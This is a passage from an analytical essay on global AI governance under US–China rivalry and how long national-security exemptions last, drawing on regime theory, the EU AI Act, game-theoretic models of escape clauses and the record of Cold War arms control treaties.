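# Global AI Governance Under Strategic Competition, and How Long National-Security Exemptions Last

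## What global AI regimes and national-security exemptions are

Global AI governance consists of the treaties, laws, summit declarations and shared practices through which states try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Many of these instruments exempt national-security work from some or all of their rules. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are competing for advantage in the technology, which raises the questions of whether rivals can maintain common rules and whether the national-security exemptions will end, shrink or become permanent.

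A French case shows what such an exemption does. Mistral, an AI company in Paris, sells its models to both civilian and military customers. Some 300 hospitals rely on Synapse, a tool that uses those models to recommend treatment to doctors, according to Mistral AI's *Synapse Medicine* (2026). In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry awarded Mistral an agreement that gives the ministry's forces, directorates and services access to its models (The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, 2026). France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, is part of that ministry. The announcement does not mention the DGSE, but suppose one of its analysts uses the same model to sift intercepted messages.

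The hospital comes under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. If the tool counts as high-risk, as AI-based medical software can, the supplier must put it through a conformity assessment (a check against the law's requirements). The European Commission explains that the hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's performance and assign a competent person to oversee it. For medical devices, these duties start only in August 2028, because an amendment of July 2026 delayed them, according to the National Law Review. The analyst will never have these duties, because *Article 2* of the Act excludes AI systems in so far as they are used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

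### What counts as a regime

The usual starting point is *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982), which defines regimes as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about how things work and what is right, norms are general rights and obligations, and rules are specific commands and bans. In plain terms, a regime is the rules, bodies and shared practices by which states govern one matter, whether or not these are legally binding.

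A one-off deal falls short of a regime. Robert Jervis, whose work Krasner draws on, gives the example of limits that armies observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing sanctuaries. Each side held back because doing so served its interests at the time, and its behaviour changed when those interests did. In a regime, states sometimes give up a short-term gain because they expect others to do the same later.

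Susan Strange, writing in the same 1982 volume, doubted that the concept of a regime is useful. She argued that the word hides the underlying power relations, and that these arrangements collapse easily once bargaining power or perceived interests change. Krasner concedes that regimes cannot matter where each state cares only about the gap between itself and its rival. Strategic competition, meaning rivalry in which each state judges an agreement partly by whether it helps the other gain power, comes close to that case. Much of the disagreement between the two sides of this debate is about how close it comes.

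Several quite different things count as regimes, or parts of one, for AI:

- A binding treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does.
- A regional law with effects abroad, such as the EU AI Act, binds companies in any country if they put their systems on the region's market.
- A summit declaration, such as the one that governments issued at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, is a political promise without legal force, made at a meeting where states also share evidence and try to align their national rules, the functions that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assigns to the AI summits.
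- A UN process, such as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel that goes with it, is open to every state.
- An export-control group coordinates what its members refuse to sell: the Wassenaar Arrangement does this for arms and sensitive technologies, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as relying on transparency and peer pressure in place of legal enforcement.

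No institution in global AI governance has authority over all the others. Scholars call a set of overlapping institutions without a hierarchy a regime complex, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) raises the possibility that AI governance will take this form. Parts of the complex may also develop into blocs, which are groups of states tied to one power's technology, supply chain or rules. A state in one bloc would face some disadvantage if it joined the other.

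The parts of global AI regimes differ a good deal in how much formal structure they have. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI governance instruments from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU AI Act got 5, the Council of Europe convention 4 and the Bletchley summit 2. The score measures only formal structure, so a high score doesn't mean that states comply. Because the instruments differ so much, there is no single answer to whether AI regimes can hold. A declaration, for example, may last for years because it requires very little of states.

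### Exemptions, and who has to justify them

In the general sense, an exemption is any provision that frees security activity from a rule. The French analyst benefits from a scope exclusion, which places an activity outside a law or treaty from the start. Under a security exception, the rule applies, but the state may break it if it can claim a security reason. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty, a government that has promised low tariffs can raise them on that ground. An escape clause suspends an obligation for a time, usually on conditions or at a cost. Under such clauses in human rights treaties, a government may restrict public assemblies during a declared emergency but must restore the right afterward.

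A withdrawal clause lets a state leave the treaty altogether, most often after six or twelve months' notice. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer counts 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, involving only 191 of the 5,416 treaties he examined.

The labels matter because each provision puts the burden of explanation in a different place.

| Provision | What the state must justify | To whom | Who can review it |
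|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Nothing, if the activity lies outside the rule | No one | A court, on where the line runs |
| Security exception | A security reason for breaking the rule | States that object | A court or panel, with less room if the clause is self-judging |
| Escape clause | An emergency or injury that fits the clause | Other parties or a monitoring body | The treaty's dispute body, and often courts at home |
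| Withdrawal clause | Usually nothing beyond notice | The other parties | In practice hardly anyone |

Arms control treaties are a partial exception to the last row. They generally require a withdrawing state to give its reasons, though that state usually decides whether those reasons are good enough.

Review in practice can also differ from review on paper. Helfer describes a study of emergency suspensions of human rights between 1976 and 2007. The countries most likely to use the escape clause openly were stable democracies with strong courts, and they generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments that faced no serious check at home had little need of the clause and tended to give no explanation when they invoked it. Both groups had the same reporting duty under the treaty, which suggests that domestic judges and voters accounted for much of the difference.

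### "Self-judging"

An exemption is self-judging when only the state using it can decide whether its conditions are met. A few words in a treaty can determine whether an exemption is self-judging. The treaty at issue in Nicaragua's 1980s case against the United States allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The International Court of Justice held that it could review those measures because the treaty lacked the GATT's wording about what a party "considers necessary". In *Self Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement*, Schill (2011) contrasts that ruling with a trade agreement between India and Singapore that makes security decisions "non-justiciable", so no arbitral tribunal may review their merits.

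The same court took a middle position between these two in 2008, in a dispute between Djibouti and France over a clause that let a state refuse legal assistance if it "considers" that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. The judges gave France very wide discretion but checked whether it had used that discretion in good faith, and found that it had. This review is light, but it still differs from no review because the government knows a judge may ask for its reasons.

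States can be inconsistent about how much review they want. In 1946 the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice except over domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". When it later sued Bulgaria over the shooting down of an airliner, Bulgaria invoked the same reservation in its defense, as reciprocity allowed. The United States at first asked the court to rule out arbitrary use of the reservation. In 1960 it dropped the case, arguing that no tribunal could review such a determination, however arbitrary. It apparently preferred to give up its claim rather than accept such review.

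Many kinds of clause can contain self-judging language. *If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese, 2009) finds it in clauses on derogation, exit, a court's jurisdiction and reservations to treaties. Current AI policy also uses such language. In June 2026 the French armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared military AI an "essential security interest" of the nation (Ministère des Armées, *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). Trade and investment treaties use the same phrase in their security exceptions. France needed no other state's agreement to make the declaration, but a court might one day have to decide how far it justifies a particular measure.

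### How to tell whether a regime has survived

A regime survives if its members stay, its obligations still bind on important matters, and breaches still have consequences. Membership is the easiest to observe but probably the least informative. The United States quit the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, and later rejoined. The Soviet Union and its allies did much the same in the 1950s. A departure is therefore stronger evidence that a regime is failing when the regime cannot function without the state that leaves, and when that state does not return.

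Coverage is harder to assess than membership because it requires comparing the text with what states do. Helfer notes that a treaty can remain in force while being "moribund in practice". For AI, the more likely problem may be a treaty that never covered the important part. An agreement that excludes the most capable military systems fails on coverage even if every signatory stays, assuming those systems were the reason for wanting an agreement.

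Krasner uses the rules that protect diplomats to show how violations affect a regime. Spies pose as diplomats and governments bug embassies, but they do it secretly, which implies that they still accept the norm. Krasner calls a regime in this condition weakened. The seizure of American diplomats in Iran, which the Iranian government approved, openly challenged the norm itself. The evidence for a violation's consequences is therefore whether the violator hides or denies the act, and whether other states protest, retaliate or go to court. Weighing this evidence takes some judgement, because Krasner warns that observers cannot infer a change in norms from behaviour alone.

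Many AI agreements will also need verification, which is how one party checks that another is complying. Without it, a regime can appear to work just because nobody has detected a breach.

### Three meanings of "permanent"

People who call security exemptions permanent may mean that the exemption clause stays in the text, that a state never lifts a measure it took under that clause (such as a tariff or a surveillance programme), or that use of the clause keeps growing. Any of these can be true without the others.

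An escape clause in trade law, though it has little to do with security, shows the difference between an exemption and the measures taken under it. Since 1947, Article XIX of the GATT has let states temporarily raise trade barriers when unforeseen imports seriously harm their producers. The United States used the clause to impose steel tariffs in March 2002 and lifted them in December 2003, after other countries had won a case against them at the World Trade Organization. Since 1995, a WTO agreement has capped such measures at eight years, or ten for developing countries. The clause itself is still in force after more than seven decades.

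A clause can become easier to use without any change to its text. States invoked Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and the number of measures rose over the period. Meanwhile, the compensation that an invoking state was supposed to provide shrank to "a trivial role", a phrase Helfer quotes.

Each meaning needs its own evidence:

- For the clause, compare the text before and after each revision, and check for a sunset clause, a provision under which a law or power expires on a set date unless someone renews it.
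- For the measure, find out whether the state has lifted it. A government that renews the same emergency power every year has one long measure, whatever the renewal papers look like. Nobody can observe "never", so the practical evidence is how long a measure has outlasted the danger that justified it.
- For use, count invocations and the kinds of activity they cover, over a long enough period to separate a trend from a single crisis.

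Evidence that security exceptions are widespread is easily mistaken for evidence that states use them. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (2022) cites a UN database in which 148 investment agreements since 2005 contain self-judging security exceptions. This count is good evidence that the clause has spread, but it doesn't measure how often states have relied on it, or for how long.

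### Why AI makes the line hard to draw

Every national-security exemption needs a boundary between security work and other work. AI, like many older technologies, is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. But a general-purpose model can summarise a patient's file and an intercepted message with the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model does), so an inspector could learn little from the model alone about what it is used for.

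Under EU law, the national-security exemption depends on the purpose for which an AI system is used, regardless of who uses it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that sells police forces and security agencies a system for identifying people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The company has to make its product comply with the AI Act because the Act covers police work. An intelligence agency that uses the product to gather intelligence is still exempt, as is a private contractor working for the agency. Terrorism is harder to classify because it threatens national security and is also a crime that police investigate, so two teams could watch the same suspect with the same software under different rules. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* suggests that the difficulty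 of separating national from public security may limit the exemption's impact.

Private development makes this harder. Mistral AI, which developed the hospitals' models, also works with the French defence ministry on robotics and embedded systems, according to its *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). A state that signs an AI agreement is therefore making promises about products that companies design and sell to both civilian and military buyers, and it may not know everything those companies can do.

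Mistral's models for the ministry will run on France's own infrastructure, and Marchandon reports that the company plans to fine-tune them, which means training them further on selected data. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a specialised military one without building anything a satellite could photograph. A civilian high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment if the system or its purpose is substantially modified, but an exempt security user can change its copy as often as it likes without one. Moving that copy to civilian or police work may involve little more than giving different people access. Even if the move is temporary, the European Commission expects the new user to verify beforehand that the copy complies with the Act.

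## How rivalry strains agreements and how exemptions can keep states in them

An agreement between rivals can fail even if both would gain from it. Suppose a deal would add 5 units to one state's wealth and 3 to another's. Both would sign if they cared only about their own, or absolute, gains. But if the second state cares about relative gains, it might refuse because the deal would leave it 2 units further behind the first.

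Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used the idea of relative gains to argue against scholars who believed that international institutions could help states cooperate without a world government. The Open University quotes him as writing that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities", because their survival depends on those capabilities. It also quotes Kenneth Waltz, who saw the problem as what the other side might do with its gains. By that reasoning, a government should worry more about a gap in AI than about an equal gap in tourism, because a rival can turn AI into military strength.

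Duncan Snidal replied that the effect is strongest between exactly two states and generally weakens as more take part. When there are many states, one that rejects a deal in order to hold back a single rival may fall behind all the others that sign. He also found that relative gains matter much less when states do not already face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes the claim about the number of states, arguing that it depends on two inaccurate assumptions.

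Adding members also makes full cooperation harder to sustain. *A Theory of International Co-operation* proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain it without an outside enforcer. Depending on the problem, three countries may be too many, or 200 may be few enough. Cooperation among all 200 or so countries holds only when the gains from it are small.

Snidal's reply is probably less reassuring for AI than for trade. AI has two leading powers, and he accepted that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states dominate.

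Concern about relative position can also lead a state to negotiate. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that states have used arms control to seek disarmament, stability and advantage, and that successful agreements served several of these purposes at once. A government may sign because a limit would hurt its rival more. Negotiations are therefore weak evidence that two states are becoming friendlier. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

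### The security dilemma

Rivalry can also grow out of purely defensive moves. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes this dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut Germany off from its colonies, whatever the British intended.

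Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building a line after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. The memo left out the case where neither built, which would have saved both sides the money.

The severity of the dilemma depends mostly on how badly a state would be hurt if it complied while the other side cheated, because a state that can survive being cheated doesn't need to cheat first. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions because the sea gave it time to respond. Austria had strong neighbours and no such time to respond, so it interfered in other states' politics early and often.

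People can disagree about how wide that margin is. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could absorb a temporary Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe. For AI, much depends on the same judgement about whether a state that discovered a rival's secret advance would still have time to catch up. Even a government that trusts its rival today has to consider the rival's next government, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

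### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating doesn't by itself explain why rivals rarely limit their arms, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. If inspectors could look anywhere at any time, they would catch cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other. In their model, two states always reach a deal if inspection has no side effects, however great the temptation to cheat, because both save the cost of arming.

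An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore require enough openness that the inspecting state would probably catch a violation, but not so much that this state would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other. If no level of openness meets both conditions, there is no deal that both sides would keep.

The minimum rises when a cheating state could arm quickly, when the new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power, or when they resemble civilian goods. The maximum falls when inspectors would also see other secrets at the same site. Rivals can avoid the problem if they can monitor each other well enough without inspectors. Between the world wars, spies and press reports were enough to track the building of large warships.

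Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq in the 1990s. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still blocked inspectors. Many of the disputed visits were to Saddam Hussein's palaces, or to the security office that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. High-level American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

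Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the two sides would have avoided the 2003 war. The recordings cannot establish this, since Washington wanted Saddam gone and might not have settled for disarmament. They do support the narrower point that a state may have a strong reason to refuse inspection even when it is not currently cheating.

States may also oppose inspections to hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed them partly because its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". If France had learned this, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers discussed limits on air and land forces at several conferences but agreed on none.

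The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how important these rivalries were, but not how much less states would have spent if inspections had been safer.

### Why dual-use technology is harder to limit

Almost every military technology has civilian counterparts, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it affects how much inspection states need. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it affects how much else an inspector would learn. The paper compares 24 military technologies, some of which changed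 category over time.

| | Few uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range rockets after 1970 | Moderate prospects, as with warships and aircraft; states spy or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Moderate prospects, as with nuclear fuel production; states accept intrusive inspections | Worst prospects, as with cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites since 1970 |

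Nuclear plants show why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors can tell the two uses apart only by looking closely. States have accepted such inspection because it reveals little about their tanks, aircraft or the rest of their economy.

The purpose of a satellite, by contrast, became harder to identify over time. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Moscow wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. Washington said the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress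 that inspections could disclose enough to create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed, including one in the late 1980s, when relations were improving.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong with satellites and cyber weapons. They predict that states will refuse to reveal algorithms that they also use in other weapons and products. They are extrapolating, because AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied and they left out technologies, such as electricity, that mainly improve other weapons. Their theory also assumes that the quality of monitoring stays constant, so a new way to verify AI agreements could change the forecast. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states can observe an attack more easily than a capability, but only after the attack has caused harm.

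### A worked example

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how a decisive lead and slow detection affect an agreement. RAND, the American research institute, pursued the underlying game theory partly for its possible use in nuclear strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

In each round, two states decide separately whether to comply with an agreement or cheat. Four payoffs are possible:

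- T, the temptation, is what a state gets by cheating while the other complies: 5.
- R, the reward, is what each gets if both comply: 3.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both cheat: 1.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a state gets by complying while the other cheats: 0.

In a single round, cheating yields a higher payoff whether the other side complies (5 against 3) or cheats (1 against 0). When the rounds repeat, a state that cheats also risks losing the gains from future cooperation. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. It is low if governments are impatient or doubt that the relationship will last.

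Suppose each state complies until it sees the other cheat, and then cheats forever. Permanent compliance is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is worth at least as much if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If a decisive lead raises T to 11, the threshold becomes 8/10, or 0.8. If T stays at 5 but cheating goes undetected for two rounds, the cheating state collects 5 twice before punishment begins. The 0.5 threshold then applies to δ², so δ must be at least the square root of 0.5, about 0.71.

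The last column of the table gives the average number of rounds, counting the current one, that the states would have to expect if δ reflected only the chance of another round.

| Case | T | Rounds of unpunished cheating | Lowest δ | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Slow detection | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| Decisive lead | 11 | 1 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Decisive lead and slow detection | 11 | 2 | 0.89 | 9.5 |

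Faster detection makes cheating less attractive, which is why perfect inspection can overcome any temptation in Coe and Vaynman's model. But punishment must still leave the cheat worse off. If cheating gave a state a lead so lasting that it still got a payoff of 3 or more in every later round, no value of δ would make compliance worthwhile.

With T raised to 11, two states could average 5.5 by taking turns exploiting each other, more than the 3 they get from steady compliance. Textbook versions of the game usually rule this out. Rivals are unlikely to take turns holding a decisive lead, so 0.8 is still a fair threshold for steady compliance.

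States in the game never make errors, but in reality a false alarm could trigger permanent punishment of a state that had complied. The game also leaves out differences in power, though a strong state may lose less than a weak one if the agreement collapses. Nor do the two sides negotiate the terms. James Fearon argued that states bargain harder when they expect to live with the result for longer, so the patience that sustains an agreement can also delay its signing. The most important omission for exemptions is domestic politics, because each state in the game is a single actor.

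### Why an escape clause can hold an agreement together

Governments sometimes break agreements they would prefer to keep, for example when a surge of imports threatens an industry just before an election. If one lapse ended all cooperation, few trade agreements would last long. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled an escape clause as a remedy.

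In the model, a government's gain from cheating changes each round with domestic pressure. The government can comply, cheat openly and end cooperation, or use the escape clause and accept a penalty, k. If k is no more than the value it places on keeping the agreement alive, it complies when the gain is smaller than k and uses the clause otherwise. If k is more than that value, it cheats openly when the gain also exceeds the value and complies otherwise.

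To show this in the worked example, suppose δ is 0.7. Cheating on a complying partner normally gains a state 2 (5 instead of 3), but in one round out of ten a crisis raises the gain to 8 (11 instead of 3). Crises strike each state separately and at random. Without an escape clause, the agreement ends at the first crisis, because a state that can get 11 by cheating will keep complying only if δ is at least 0.8.

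If the agreement adds a clause that lowers a state's payoff by 3 when used, using it is worthwhile in a crisis but not in a normal round. Each state gets about 3.1 from an average round under the agreement, compared with 1 after a breakdown. Over all future rounds, that difference is worth about 5 today. A state in a crisis would therefore rather lose 3 and return to compliance than leave the agreement.

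The other state tolerates this because it may need the clause later. It can also see the payment, which indicates that the state using the clause intends to return to compliance. No one has to force that state to pay, since refusing would count as open cheating. The institution confirms the payment and tells the other members. Rosendorff and Milner add that an escape clause makes agreements easier to conclude because the original terms do not permanently fix the division of gains.

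Their historical evidence is suggestive, and they say that a proper test was beyond the scope of the article. From 1970 to around 2000, states used antidumping rules, which unlike the GATT's escape clause let them restrict imports without owing compensation, more than 2,000 times. They used the escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. The periods and legal conditions differ, but the gap is in the direction the model predicts.

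States write flexibility into most treaties. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Escape clauses appear in 19 percent and withdrawal provisions in 70 percent. Only 13 agreements, around 6 percent, have no escape clause, no withdrawal provision and no limit on their duration. These numbers fit the idea that states want a way out before they commit, but they can't show that the clauses keep states in, because negotiators may add them mainly to treaties they expect to cause trouble.

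The percentages combine all four subjects, so the rate for security treaties alone could be quite different. Koremenos does report enforcement by subject in *The Continent of International Law*. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements contain formal punishment provisions, but a much smaller share of security agreements do. International organisations formally help to monitor 63 percent of disarmament agreements but less than a quarter of other security agreements. Outside disarmament, a state that misuses a security exemption will therefore often face neither a formal penalty nor an international monitor.

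### When the exemption is free

Rosendorff and Milner's argument depends on there being a penalty for using the clause. If that penalty, k, is zero in the worked example, both states use the clause in every round, crisis or not, and each gets 1, the same as with no agreement. Both states remain members and formally break no rules, but the agreement no longer constrains them.

When a state uses a self-judging exemption, other states may still retaliate, courts may check for good faith, and voters may object. But self-judging language makes a tribunal less likely to reject the state's reasons. The remaining consequences depend on whether others can see that the state has used the exemption and are strong enough to respond. A great power dealing with small partners may face only minor consequences.

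Strategic competition creates a further problem because the pressure seldom lets up. If crises came in half of all rounds in the worked example, instead of one in ten, keeping the agreement would be worth about 2.9, and a state would leave rather than accept the penalty of 3 for using the clause. Negotiators could lower the penalty, but states would then be more tempted to use the clause in normal times. Rosendorff and Milner say that their main result holds if both states come under pressure at once, but they have in mind temporary events such as price shocks. Pressure from a rival's AI programme may last, and each side's use of a security exemption can give the other a reason to use its own.

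The model supports scope exclusions even less. A state whose military AI lies outside an agreement never has to invoke an exemption, so it incurs no penalty and other members learn nothing about its intentions. Coe and Vaynman's limit on openness provides a better argument for such exclusions. A government may accept inspectors in its civilian facilities only if they stay out of its military ones, and partial inspection can be enough for a deal. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for instance, provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

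That bargain works best when military work depends heavily on what is inspected. Iran could not have built a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspecting its civilian plants was useful. With AI, a state could copy a model from a civilian data centre to an excluded military one, and inspectors at the civilian site might see nothing unusual.

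## Which arms control agreements survived great-power rivalry

Rival governments have been signing arms control agreements since long before AI, so there is a record of which ones lasted. These are nine of the best known.

| Agreement, year signed | Parties | How they checked compliance | Fate by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | US, UK and USSR, then more than 120 states; not France or China | Each state's own detectors | In force |
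| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Nearly every state; not India, Pakistan or Israel | International inspectors at civilian nuclear sites | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nearly 190 states | No inspections | In force; the USSR broke it in secret |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | US and USSR | Satellites and other intelligence | US left in 2002 |
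| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | US and USSR | On-site inspections until 2001 | US left in 2019 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1990 | 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states, later 30 | Inspections and data exchange | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
| Open Skies, 1992 | 34 states at its peak | Observation flights, which were the treaty's purpose | US left in 2020, Russia in 2021; in force for the rest |
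| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 193 states | International inspectors | In force; Syria used chemical weapons while a member |
| New START, 2010 | US and Russia | Inspections until 2020, data exchange until 2023 | Expired in February 2026 |

The United States and Russia both remain in four of the nine agreements, and none of those four ever capped either side's nuclear arsenal. Of the five they left or let expire, four limited the forces the two sides held against each other, and the Open Skies Treaty let each side photograph those forces.

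Relations between rivals explain less about whether an agreement survives than one might expect. The ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, lasted through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s. It also survived a dispute over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, judged a clear violation but not a militarily significant one. The United States left in 2002, when it was on fairly good terms with Russia, because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea.

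### The test ban, which lasted

By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had conducted more than 550 atmospheric nuclear tests, and the fallout had caused international outcry. That August they and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. They could not agree on a verification system, according to the Nuclear Museum. Each side relied on its own instruments, which could detect fallout and shock waves from far away.

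The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbade any explosion that sent radioactive debris across the testing country's border, but underground tests sometimes leaked. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) show that American monitors collected debris in the Far East after a Soviet test in January 1965. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador and said it might have been an accident. The ambassador replied that no debris had left Soviet territory. The Soviet government also thought the treaty covered only particles, while the American government thought it covered gases too.

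Two years later Moscow asked Washington to stop bringing up such incidents, saying others could exploit them to undermine the treaty. A State Department paper describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" to keep leaks quiet. Washington had its own reasons to keep quiet. In December 1970 an American test in Nevada called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high, and Canada detected particles from it. The United States then halted underground tests for six months and worked on containing them better.

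Breaches therefore had only mild consequences. Both governments denied or hid their leaks, which by Krasner's reasoning suggests that they still accepted the norm. They could also be relaxed about breaches because the treaty required little of them. The State Department concedes that it "did not have much practical effect" on weapons development. As a National Security Council staff paper noted, the treaty did rule out most plans to use nuclear explosives for excavation projects such as canals. Moscow minded this more than Washington did.

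A ban on all nuclear tests, which would have demanded more, has fared much worse. Under President Carter, Air Force advisers objected that underground tests were needed to check ageing weapons and design new ones. The comprehensive treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996 is still not in force, although 179 states have ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

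Comparing the two bans is useful because they share a subject and the same main rivals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of military value, because small underground explosions are also harder to detect, especially in a large cavity that muffles the shock. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, announced that the United States set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada in September 2026 to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China is conducting muffled tests in secret.

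### The Soviet biological programme, which broke a treaty in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing.

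The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. In the 1990s a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

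Defectors did more than monitoring to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the work had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits petered out within a few years, partly because Russia kept its military laboratories closed. When negotiators drafted an inspection system for all the convention's members, the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose biodefence work and company secrets without catching cheats. This is close to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting violations and protecting secrets.

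No major power has left the convention, so by membership it looks like a success. But its coverage failed for nearly two decades in the case of the state that mattered most to its rivals. The convention may have lasted partly because it has no inspections, since members seldom leave over a violation that nobody can prove.

### The INF Treaty, which collapsed

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, more than three times as many warheads as the United States removed. Inspectors watched the destruction, and Americans monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock.

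Hafemeister attributes the early violations mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. In March 1990, for example, the Soviets refused for ten days to let the Americans x-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk, but relented once the Americans changed their procedures. A more serious dispute concerned 72 missiles that Moscow had passed to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. Washington called this a probable violation and accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith, but stayed in the treaty. American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they didn't want to discuss the missiles they shared with West Germany.

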